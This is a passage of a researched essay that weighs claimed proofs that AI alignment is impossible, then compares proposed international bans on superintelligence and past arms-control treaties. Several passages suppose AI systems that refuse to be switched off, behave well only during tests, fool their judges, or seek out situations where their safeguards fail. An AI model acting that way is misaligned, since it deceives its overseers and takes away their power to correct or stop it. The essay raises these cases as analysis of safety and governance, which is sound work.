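A better design might avoid these dangers, or at least make them rare. Several writers claim to have proved that no design could be good enough, which the word "impossible" in step 4 of the argument requires. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people use "impossible" to mean either that something contradicts stated axioms or only "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense, while Yampolskiy sets out to use it in the first.

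A proof can also establish something weaker than impossibility. Trisecting every angle with a ruler and compass is impossible. Somebody may well have guessed how many hairs Julius Caesar had, but nobody can check the guess. Finding the prime factors of a thousand-digit number is possible and easy to check, but it is usually far too much work. A ban on superintelligence would have to last for ever if safe alignment is like trisecting angles, but it might only have to last until somebody had done the work if alignment is like factoring.

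### Learning to act like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. This means that the computing needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could supply it. If they are right, an accurate model of people is out of reach, and so is every design that depends on learning one. They don't use this to argue for a ban. They conclude that machines with human-like minds are astronomically unlikely in the next few decades. But the proof would not exclude a superintelligence that was brilliant at physics and hopeless at people, which is hardly reassuring.

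They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do and free use of any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it, drawn from a probability distribution D. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every power of n. If five out of 100 behaviours are human-like in each situation, a program that chooses at random will succeed 5 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 5.01 per cent of the time. The learning method doesn't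 have to work on every attempt, provided its chance of working isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is too hard. The solver receives strings of n bits, each string labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

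Dr Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance if we treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find a short program that predicts labels better than a coin flip, and we can confirm this by testing it on fresh strings. If no perfect short program exists, whatever the method produces will fail that test. So a fast method for imitating people would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which hardly any computer scientist believes is possible.

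Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step that turns strings into situations. Dr Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the strings and labels in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method might imitate people very well and still be useless on labels produced by a cipher. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

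Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work just as well with photographs in place of behaviour. It would then show that no machine can learn even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. It would also rule out learning to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, although machines have done this since 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues do limit the sources to those that a computer can sample quickly, and Guerzhoy considers whether this fixes the proof. It doesn't, because the limit still allows streams of gibberish that no human would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also call today's impressive systems "decoys" whose performance cannot scale up to human cognition, but they base this claim on the proof itself.

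People have very limited working memories, so Guerzhoy doubts that they can carry out any algorithm. If they could, human behaviour would contain all the hard sources, which might repair the argument. He also gives the example of someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random key that she uses once and keeps secret. Neither a machine nor her husband could learn to predict what she writes, but nobody would conclude that her husband doesn't know her. A successful repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that behaviour of this kind is hard to learn. It would also have to account for learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour, as some network designs suit images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a method exists, only that nobody has ruled it out. Centaur, which predicts people's choices in familiar experiments, is some evidence that parts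 of human behaviour are learnable.

The journal that published the original proof accepted Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either evolution was astronomically lucky or fast methods exist for all those hard problems. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because "intractable" describes how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, whereas evolution solved a problem of one size, with a whole planet and several billion years available. But the same point would weaken even a repaired version of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, since it would show how the computation grows without showing how much is needed for a mind the size of ours.

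### No test for every program

Other arguments concern checking a system instead of building it. According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Such arguments go back to Alan Turing's halting problem.

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a tester existed, you could write a program that feeds its own code to the tester, then runs for ever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it won't. The tester would be wrong about this program, so it couldn't work for every program.

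Any harmless program P can be built into a program Q that runs P and, if P ever stops, opens the valves at a chemical plant. Q does harm if and only if P stops, so a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting, which cannot exist. For example, P might check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and a perfect test for harm would have to settle that question to determine whether Q is safe.

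An engineer doesn't have to answer that question, because she can refuse to install Q. She can use a tester that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and run only the programs it labels safe. Turing's theorem means that some programs will always get "don't know", but it doesn't imply that a useful program must be among them. Yampolskiy accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. The theorem also applies to software for lifts and aircraft, which engineers routinely certify. The formally verified designs for AI likewise depend on choosing a program that someone can check.

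Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of results of this kind, including Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether programs halt to almost any property of what programs do. They conclude that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Their table records how well each result has been proved. They count the impossibility of containing a superintelligence as proved, but mark Yampolskiy's own claim that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

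Yampolskiy focuses on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because it is probably the hardest case. He argues that if we could control that, we could control anything simpler. This is true, but failing to control the hardest system wouldn't show that we can't control an easier one. He adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, although a ban would aim to prevent that.

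He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for "100% Safe AI", and that anything less is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. His argument depends mostly on the second claim. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would fail his standard, but so would a world without AI, which would still face asteroids and pandemics. The argument still needs an estimate of the risk, which no theorem about halting can provide.

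In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) try to show that the engineer can't avoid the problem by choosing a convenient program. They argue that any generally intelligent system must be Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory), and that nobody can fully predict such a system. This is at least partly right, because a machine that runs whatever program it is given might be given Q, so no test can determine what it will do for every input.

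But safety doesn't require predicting everything a system will do. A laptop can run any computation that fits in its memory, but an engineer can prove that it will never open a plant's valves if nothing connects it to them. The proof would be much harder if the laptop could talk the plant's workers into opening the valves. That difficulty doesn't come from the halting problem, because it would remain even if every program were certain to halt.

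Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also show that someone can believe alignment is impossible without wanting a ban. They recommend having many AI systems with different goals that keep one another in check, and argue that the chance of all of them turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If ten independent systems each have a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, so the plan depends on the other systems being able to stop any that turn harmful.

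### Are safe systems vanishingly rare?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and claims that aligning AI by machine learning is a logical contradiction, which five mathematical "pillars of impossibility" confirm. (A later passage of the same paper calls its results "not a declaration of impossibility".)

The supposed contradiction rests on the false assumption that a learner needs a complete set of examples. According to the argument, people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a complicated task, but to make the machine safe they must give it examples that cover every safety rule, which they can't do without first writing down the rules. Yet machines learn to recognise cats from incomplete examples, even though nobody can write down all the rules for what a cat looks like. Machines that learn this way sometimes make mistakes, so the argument counts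 only against perfect safety.

One of the five pillars is a theorem that safe systems have measure zero among the possible settings of a certain type of neural network, which means that a setting chosen at random has zero probability of being safe. Yao estimates that for a network with a million adjustable numbers, a search would need around 2^1,000,000 attempts.

In the proof, a network with settings w has a safety margin M(w) and counts as safe if M(w) is at least ε. The proof also assumes that M(w) changes continuously with w, so any network whose margin exceeds ε must have safe neighbours. If ε is 1 and M(w) is 3, for example, a small enough change might reduce the margin to 2.9, which is still safe. All settings close enough to w are therefore safe, and together they fill a volume greater than zero. This contradicts the proof's claim that even the smallest change can push the margin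 below ε.

Yao's own experiment doesn't support the claim that safe policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. This is a weaker standard than the theorem's, but if safe policies had measure zero by that standard, the experiment would have found none. Yao's further claims that training will almost never reach a safe system, and that no finite amount of data can pick one out, both depend on safe policies having measure zero or being even rarer, so they lose their support too.

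The theorem about checking is much better. For any formula with m yes-or-no variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so a fast method that worked for every formula would be as surprising as one for Perfect-vs-Chance.

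However, Yao proves this only for an inspector who requires an error rate below 2^−m, which means no errors. With 300 variables, a single wrong input out of about 10^90 would be too many. An inspector who could accept one error in a thousand could try about 3,000 inputs at random and, if the policy handled them all safely, be 95 per cent confident that it met her standard. Some formulas are also easy to check. Anyone can see that "it is raining or it is not raining" is always true without trying every combination, and designers can look for systems that are equally easy to reason about.

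Yao has a good reply to the inspector. A powerful system won't meet inputs at random, and if its goals conflict with ours, it will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. Yao also calculates that a system making a thousand decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would make an error every 11.6 days. That is alarming if every error is a catastrophe, as Yao assumes, but most errors aren't, even in dangerous jobs. These are good reasons to demand much more than 3,000 random tests, but they don't show that no system could meet the demand.

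The remaining pillars are less mathematical than they sound. One is that a machine would need more than a million real examples to learn about a one-in-a-million disaster, but people learn not to smoke in a fireworks factory without seeing one explode. Another is that the rules of safety contain more information than any feasible network could store, though Yao measures neither quantity. The rough estimate discussed earlier put human values at between 100 megabytes and a terabyte. A network with 70 billion parameters, like Centaur, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it isn't obvious which is larger. Yao only sketches a proof of the last claim, that training a system to be more capable generally makes it less safe, and experiments would be a better way to test it.

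### Is there anything definite to aim at?

Großmann argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody could guarantee hitting one, and that hitting it would not be enough to keep society safe.

People disagree about values and change their minds about them, and AI systems may influence those changes. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did terrible harm, someone who judged by results would have to call that AI misaligned in hindsight, even if it had done what its designers wanted. Großmann concludes that people should judge a system against a target they fixed before it acted. But a target fixed in advance is a definition, and people can apply it even if it is disputed and will need revising, as courts do with laws.

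The argument that alignment is undefined therefore depends on the premise that a proper target would be unique and permanent. Großmann discusses a proposal to drop this premise and align AI with principles that a fair process produces. The reply is that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but people have made some progress with fair processes, and the new problem isn't necessarily insoluble. People who will never agree on what a good life is might still agree that a machine should not kill everybody.

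Großmann uses "solvable" to mean that someone could guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. Besides Alfonseca and colleagues, the paper cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. Despite the paper's much bolder title, Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that designers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

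Großmann's point about scale is more persuasive than the theorems. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. That wouldn't matter much if each failure were a rude email, but it would if each were a recipe for a plague. Approximate alignment may therefore be good enough for one use and disastrous for another, and a proof that perfect alignment is impossible doesn't help us tell which uses are safe.

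The claim that alignment would not be enough is about how much alignment would achieve, not whether it is possible. For example, police who go where a computer sends them will record more crime there, so the computer sends even more police. Großmann also describes an experiment in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though both used the same models, trained on the same ethical principles. Großmann concedes that neither this experiment nor similar studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

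Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that AI development should stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. If Großmann is right that the problem can't be solved once and for all, such a ban would never end. Großmann would rather monitor AI's effects on society and make institutions more resilient.

| Work | What it establishes | Which systems it covers | What follows for safe alignment |
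|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooij and colleagues | No fast method can learn from every source of data, on standard assumptions | Learners that must cope with any source | Nothing yet, because nobody has shown that human behaviour is a hard source |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No test can always tell whether a program will do harm | All sufficiently expressive programs, taken together | No universal guarantee |
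| Yampolskiy | Perfect safety is probably out of reach | Superintelligence that improves itself | No complete guarantee |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | Nobody can predict everything the system will do | Turing-complete systems | No complete guarantee |
| Yao, on checking | Finding out whether a policy ever errs is coNP-complete | Policies flexible enough to compute any formula | Difficulty in the worst case |
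| Yao, on rarity | Nothing, because the proof contradicts itself | One common type of neural network | Nothing |
| Großmann | No new theorem, but a collection of worst-case results and examples of failure | Complex systems in open-ended use | No general guarantee |

None of these results shows that safe alignment is impossible. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem about inferring preferences is an impossibility result, but it applies only to machines built without any assumptions about how people choose.

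### Does a safe superintelligence exist among possible programs?

A simple argument suggests that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle. Suppose a group of wise people could steer the world well if they had a century to think about each decision. In theory, someone could write a table listing every situation they might face, up to some length of description, and what they would decide in each. A computer could follow the table, so there is a program that acts as well as those people would but answers instantly instead of after a century. Yudkowsky wrote that a single counterexample would refute the claim that friendly AI is impossible, and this program seems to be one.

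One objection might be that a real superintelligence would improve itself, and nobody could predict the result. The usual answer is that a system better than people at everything should also be better at refraining from modifying itself. Doubts about whether the wise people would succeed are harder to answer. If nobody could handle such power safely, even with a century to think about each step, the table would just record their mistakes.

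Even if the argument is right, it doesn't help anyone build the program. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe a situation, the table needs about 10^301 rows, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A much shorter program might do the same job, but the argument doesn't show what it would contain. Similarly, mathematicians have known for more than a century that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody knows which, let alone how to do it.

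People might not recognise the program if they had it. They could test it, but a program that behaved well only during tests would also pass, and Friedl and colleagues have shown that correct answers in training can't always separate an honest system from one that imitates its judges. They could also ask the program to prove that it was safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a particular program from coming with a proof. But somebody would first have to state mathematically what the proof should show.

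## What would an international ban on superintelligence prohibit?

Nobody has shown how to build a safe superintelligence or proved that it can't be done. Several groups think governments should forbid anyone to build superintelligence while the question is open. Their proposals range from a single sentence to draft treaties of more than a dozen articles.

The single sentence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, released it in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch, and the institute's list of open letters has since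 put the number at 134,015. (One version of the Statement's own page gives 71,390, which is probably an older count.)

### Capability, computing or research

The Statement would ban AI systems based on what they can do. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This matches what the signatories fear, but an inspector would find it hard to apply, because nobody can predict with confidence what a new system will be able to do until someone has trained it. By then, a banned system may already exist.

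For this reason, the longer proposals also limit computing. Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and systems trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025) describes a limit on capability as preferable, but uses FLOP instead because developers can estimate it before training starts.

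Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had already proposed such a limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which sets two thresholds. Developers who use more than 10^21 FLOP must show that they are following safeguards, such as outside audits. States must prohibit both civilians and soldiers from developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing they need. This goes further than the Statement, because it covers machines that only match people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.

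A fixed limit on FLOP gradually stops working if researchers keep finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24/3^5, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, in five years. Miotti proposes that states review the limit at least once a year and lower it. But a falling limit would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible, and would instead restrict research into better training methods.

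*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict the most research. It covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind leading models, even one that only makes them cheaper to run. The MIRI agreement, published in November 2025, shares much of the draft's wording but covers only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. Under both texts, officials would decide which of the restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

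### What a laboratory could still do

If the MIRI agreement came into force, the restrictions on a university laboratory training a language model would depend mostly on how much computing it planned to use.

| Training | Rule under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
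| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

If a laboratory plans to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation required. American and Chinese inspectors must visit the site and approve the plan in writing. The laboratory may use only training methods on an approved list. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day, can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if it sees something worrying.

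Developers were already exceeding these limits in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using these models, partly because many of them are available for anyone to download and could not be recalled. Miotti's treaty also prohibits possession and use, so states would have to withdraw them.

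The MIRI agreement would also limit hardware. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and make sure it was in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. New chips would go straight to monitored facilities, and the governing council could limit how many were made each year.

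The limit on chips helps to enforce the limit on training. In a fast, low-precision mode and at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the level that the agreement prohibits altogether. The laboratory could therefore do its planned training secretly on undeclared chips in a little over five weeks, but reaching the prohibited level would take far longer. The 16-chip limit is a compromise, since smaller clusters are harder to find. The notes to the book's treaty describe it as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe.

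The laboratory's staff could continue working on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications. They could not do, teach, fund or publish work on banned topics, which include much more efficient ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips.

It isn't clear whether a ban would cover some alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped make language models follow people's wishes, but it also made them much more useful. If officials banned the next method of this kind because it increased capability, they might delay the research that is supposed to end the ban.

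The agreement restricts running existing models much less than training new ones. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if a model could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control what people ran as well as what they trained, which would be far more intrusive. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). If he is right, the terms drafted in 2025 may already be too weak.

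### Who would have to join

Miotti's treaty would be open to all states, and its signatories would promise to negotiate an enforcement agency later. The book's treaty would create one immediately, under a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats on this council, but no vetoes. Other members could therefore outvote the United States or China on whether to inspect a site on its own territory, which both governments would probably dislike.

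The MIRI agreement would give the United States and China much more power than other members. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest changes, but the United States and China could amend it without their consent. This is unfair to the other countries, although it reflects where most of the leading AI development takes place.

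Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The agreement therefore has to cover the whole world eventually. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, but sellers would normally refuse non-members. Countries that tried to build a superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

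MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though the drafters think an uncontrolled race would carry a greater risk of tyranny.

### When would the ban end?

| Proposal | What it prohibits | Who must join | What stays permitted | What would end it |
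|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | AI tools | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support |
| Miotti's treaty | AI above 10^24 FLOP, and human-level AI of any size | Open to all states | Smaller systems, with safeguards above 10^21 FLOP | "Compelling evidence" that an international agency can build it safely |
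| The book's treaty | Superintelligence, training above 10^24 FLOP, and a wide range of AI research | As many states as possible, under a 15-member council | Existing models, and smaller training runs | No stated condition |
| MIRI agreement | Superintelligence, training above 10^24 FLOP, and a narrower range of research | The United States and China first, then everyone | Existing models, smaller training runs and specific applications | A decision by the United States and China |

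The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, so public opposition could keep it in place even after scientists were satisfied. It doesn't specify who would decide when either condition had been met. Miotti gives the decision to an international agency, which would also study how to control very powerful AI and so would be judging its own work. The clause giving it this power mentions only the computing limit, so on a strict reading the separate ban on human-level AI would remain.

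The treaty published with the book has no end date and no clause about lifting the ban. A majority of its council could raise the FLOP limits, but any member state could block an amendment that removed the ban.

The articles of the MIRI agreement also have no end date. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that governments might set for lifting the ban, but leave the details open to debate. These include an alignment field with years of success, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. But the articles would not require the United States and China to meet any of these conditions before lifting the ban, or to lift it once they were met.

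A ban that ends on scientific consensus is a pause only if safe alignment is possible, and nobody knows whether it is. If it is possible, and each year of the ban brings, say, a 5 per cent chance of a well-founded consensus, the ban would last 20 years on average. If safe alignment is impossible, a well-founded consensus will never arrive and the ban should be permanent.

People living under the ban would have trouble telling which situation they were in. Someone who began by thinking that the two were equally likely would, after 20 years without a consensus, put the chance that alignment is impossible at

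0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^20),

or about 74 per cent. After 50 years it would be about 93 per cent. The 5 per cent is an invented number, but any similar figure leads to the same problem. The case for keeping the ban would get stronger with time, and so, probably, would people's impatience with it. A mistaken consensus could also end the ban early.

How long the ban lasts also depends on what scientists mean by "safely". If they adopt Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety, the ban will never end, even if somebody finds a design that is safer than flying. If they accept a small risk, the impossibility theorems don't rule out an eventual agreement that superintelligence can be built safely. Scher and colleagues reject a 10 per cent chance of extinction but don't say what chance they would accept.

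### What scientists would have to agree about human models

Scientists could reach this consensus without settling whether ethics depends on human minds. They would only need to agree that a particular design was safe, and the design would determine what they needed to know about models of humans.

If a superintelligence pursued human values directly, scientists would have to show that its version of those values would hold up under powerful optimisation. High accuracy in tests would not be enough, because Cross and colleagues proved that a function can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. Scientists would also need an agreed account of which human choices count as mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that observing people can't provide one, and scientists have no special authority to decide whether Ruth's cake is a pleasure or a mistake. Public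 buy-in would therefore help in choosing the values as well as in approving the finished machine.

Researchers who trained a design on human judgements would need a way to tell an honest system from one that had learned to predict its judges. If they instead confined a superintelligence to physics, they would need good reason to think that it would stay ignorant of people as it became more capable, or that it would be safe even if it learned about them.

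The Statement's word "controllably" adds another requirement. A value-aligned superintelligence might be safe but not controllable, for example if it refused to let people switch it off because it correctly expected them to regret doing so. The Statement therefore seems to favour systems that accept correction, whereas the MIRI conditions refer more generally to alignment. None of the proposals makes the treatment of simulated minds a condition for ending the ban, so a system could qualify while committing mind crime on a large scale.

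The evidence would be hard to get while the ban lasted, because researchers could experiment only on weaker systems. A method that works on a system too weak to fool its judges may fail on one that can fool them easily. Years of success with weaker systems would be encouraging, but researchers would also need a theory explaining why the method would keep working on stronger ones.

They would also have to consider what developers would do next. The Statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely", which is stronger than agreement that it can be. Knowing one safe design would not stop a careless company from building a different one. Scher and colleagues suggest a single development project under global monitoring, so ending the ban need not let everyone build whatever they like.

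### Slowing down or prohibiting

Many people now asking for restraint want to slow AI development rather than prohibit superintelligence. If developers are four years away from superintelligence, halving their speed gives alignment researchers eight years, after which superintelligence is built whether or not they have finished. A conditional prohibition makes developers wait until the alignment research is finished, however long that takes.

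AI companies disagree even about slowing down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These measures would leave companies free to keep working towards superintelligence. Wang, despite his employer's position, wants the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, but he did not call for a ban.

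Some legislators want a ban on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. In November, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The White House has taken a much milder approach. The accord that President Trump and several technology executives signed in September is voluntary and relies mainly on companies regulating themselves.

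The United Nations has not proposed a ban on superintelligence either. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear", but he repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons. French President Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market.

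Campaigners for a ban find this too timid. In a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to the MIRI plan, are far from agreeing to it. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, wrote in Foreign Affairs in December that each seems to think it must beat the other to military and economic dominance. In a Greek version of the essay, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Trager (2026) writes that distrust has overshadowed their talks on AI safety and that there is little hope for now of a binding treaty even on the pace of development.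 He proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that oversee global finance.

MIRI's researchers admitted in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the admission in the conference version, published in July. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement argues that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. In the meantime, MIRI suggests working up to a ban in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries announced in September resembles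 part of the second stage, but neither country has agreed to limit training.

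## What did past arms-control treaties achieve?

Governments have previously agreed to give up technologies that each hoped would give it an advantage. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's plan, Scher (2025) cites the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He warns against concluding that a ban on superintelligence would be normal or easy. Critics of arms control cite many of the same treaties because states broke several of them.

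### Battleships and atomic bombs

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total weight of their battleships. The Americans and the British could each keep 525,000 tons, the Japanese 315,000, and the French and Italians 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the United States could have 15 ships of the maximum size and Japan nine. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships, and all five countries agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years.

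The treaty had no inspectors. Foreigners could see that a shipyard was building a battleship, since that took years, but they couldn't weigh it. Several Japanese cruisers were well above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. The British confirmed that Italy had cheated when the cruiser *Gorizia* had to use their dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The treaty also capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built a lot of them until a further treaty limited the number in 1930. Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

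The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it would not surrender its veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to stop their bomb project and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make them. A UN commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody could carry it out without the Soviets, who tested their first bomb in 1949.

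### Keeping the bomb from spreading

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, is probably part of the reason. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China already had nuclear weapons and may keep them, but must pursue disarmament. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may have nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

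The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. Each country reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). This has worked very well at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full safeguards, and no state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty.

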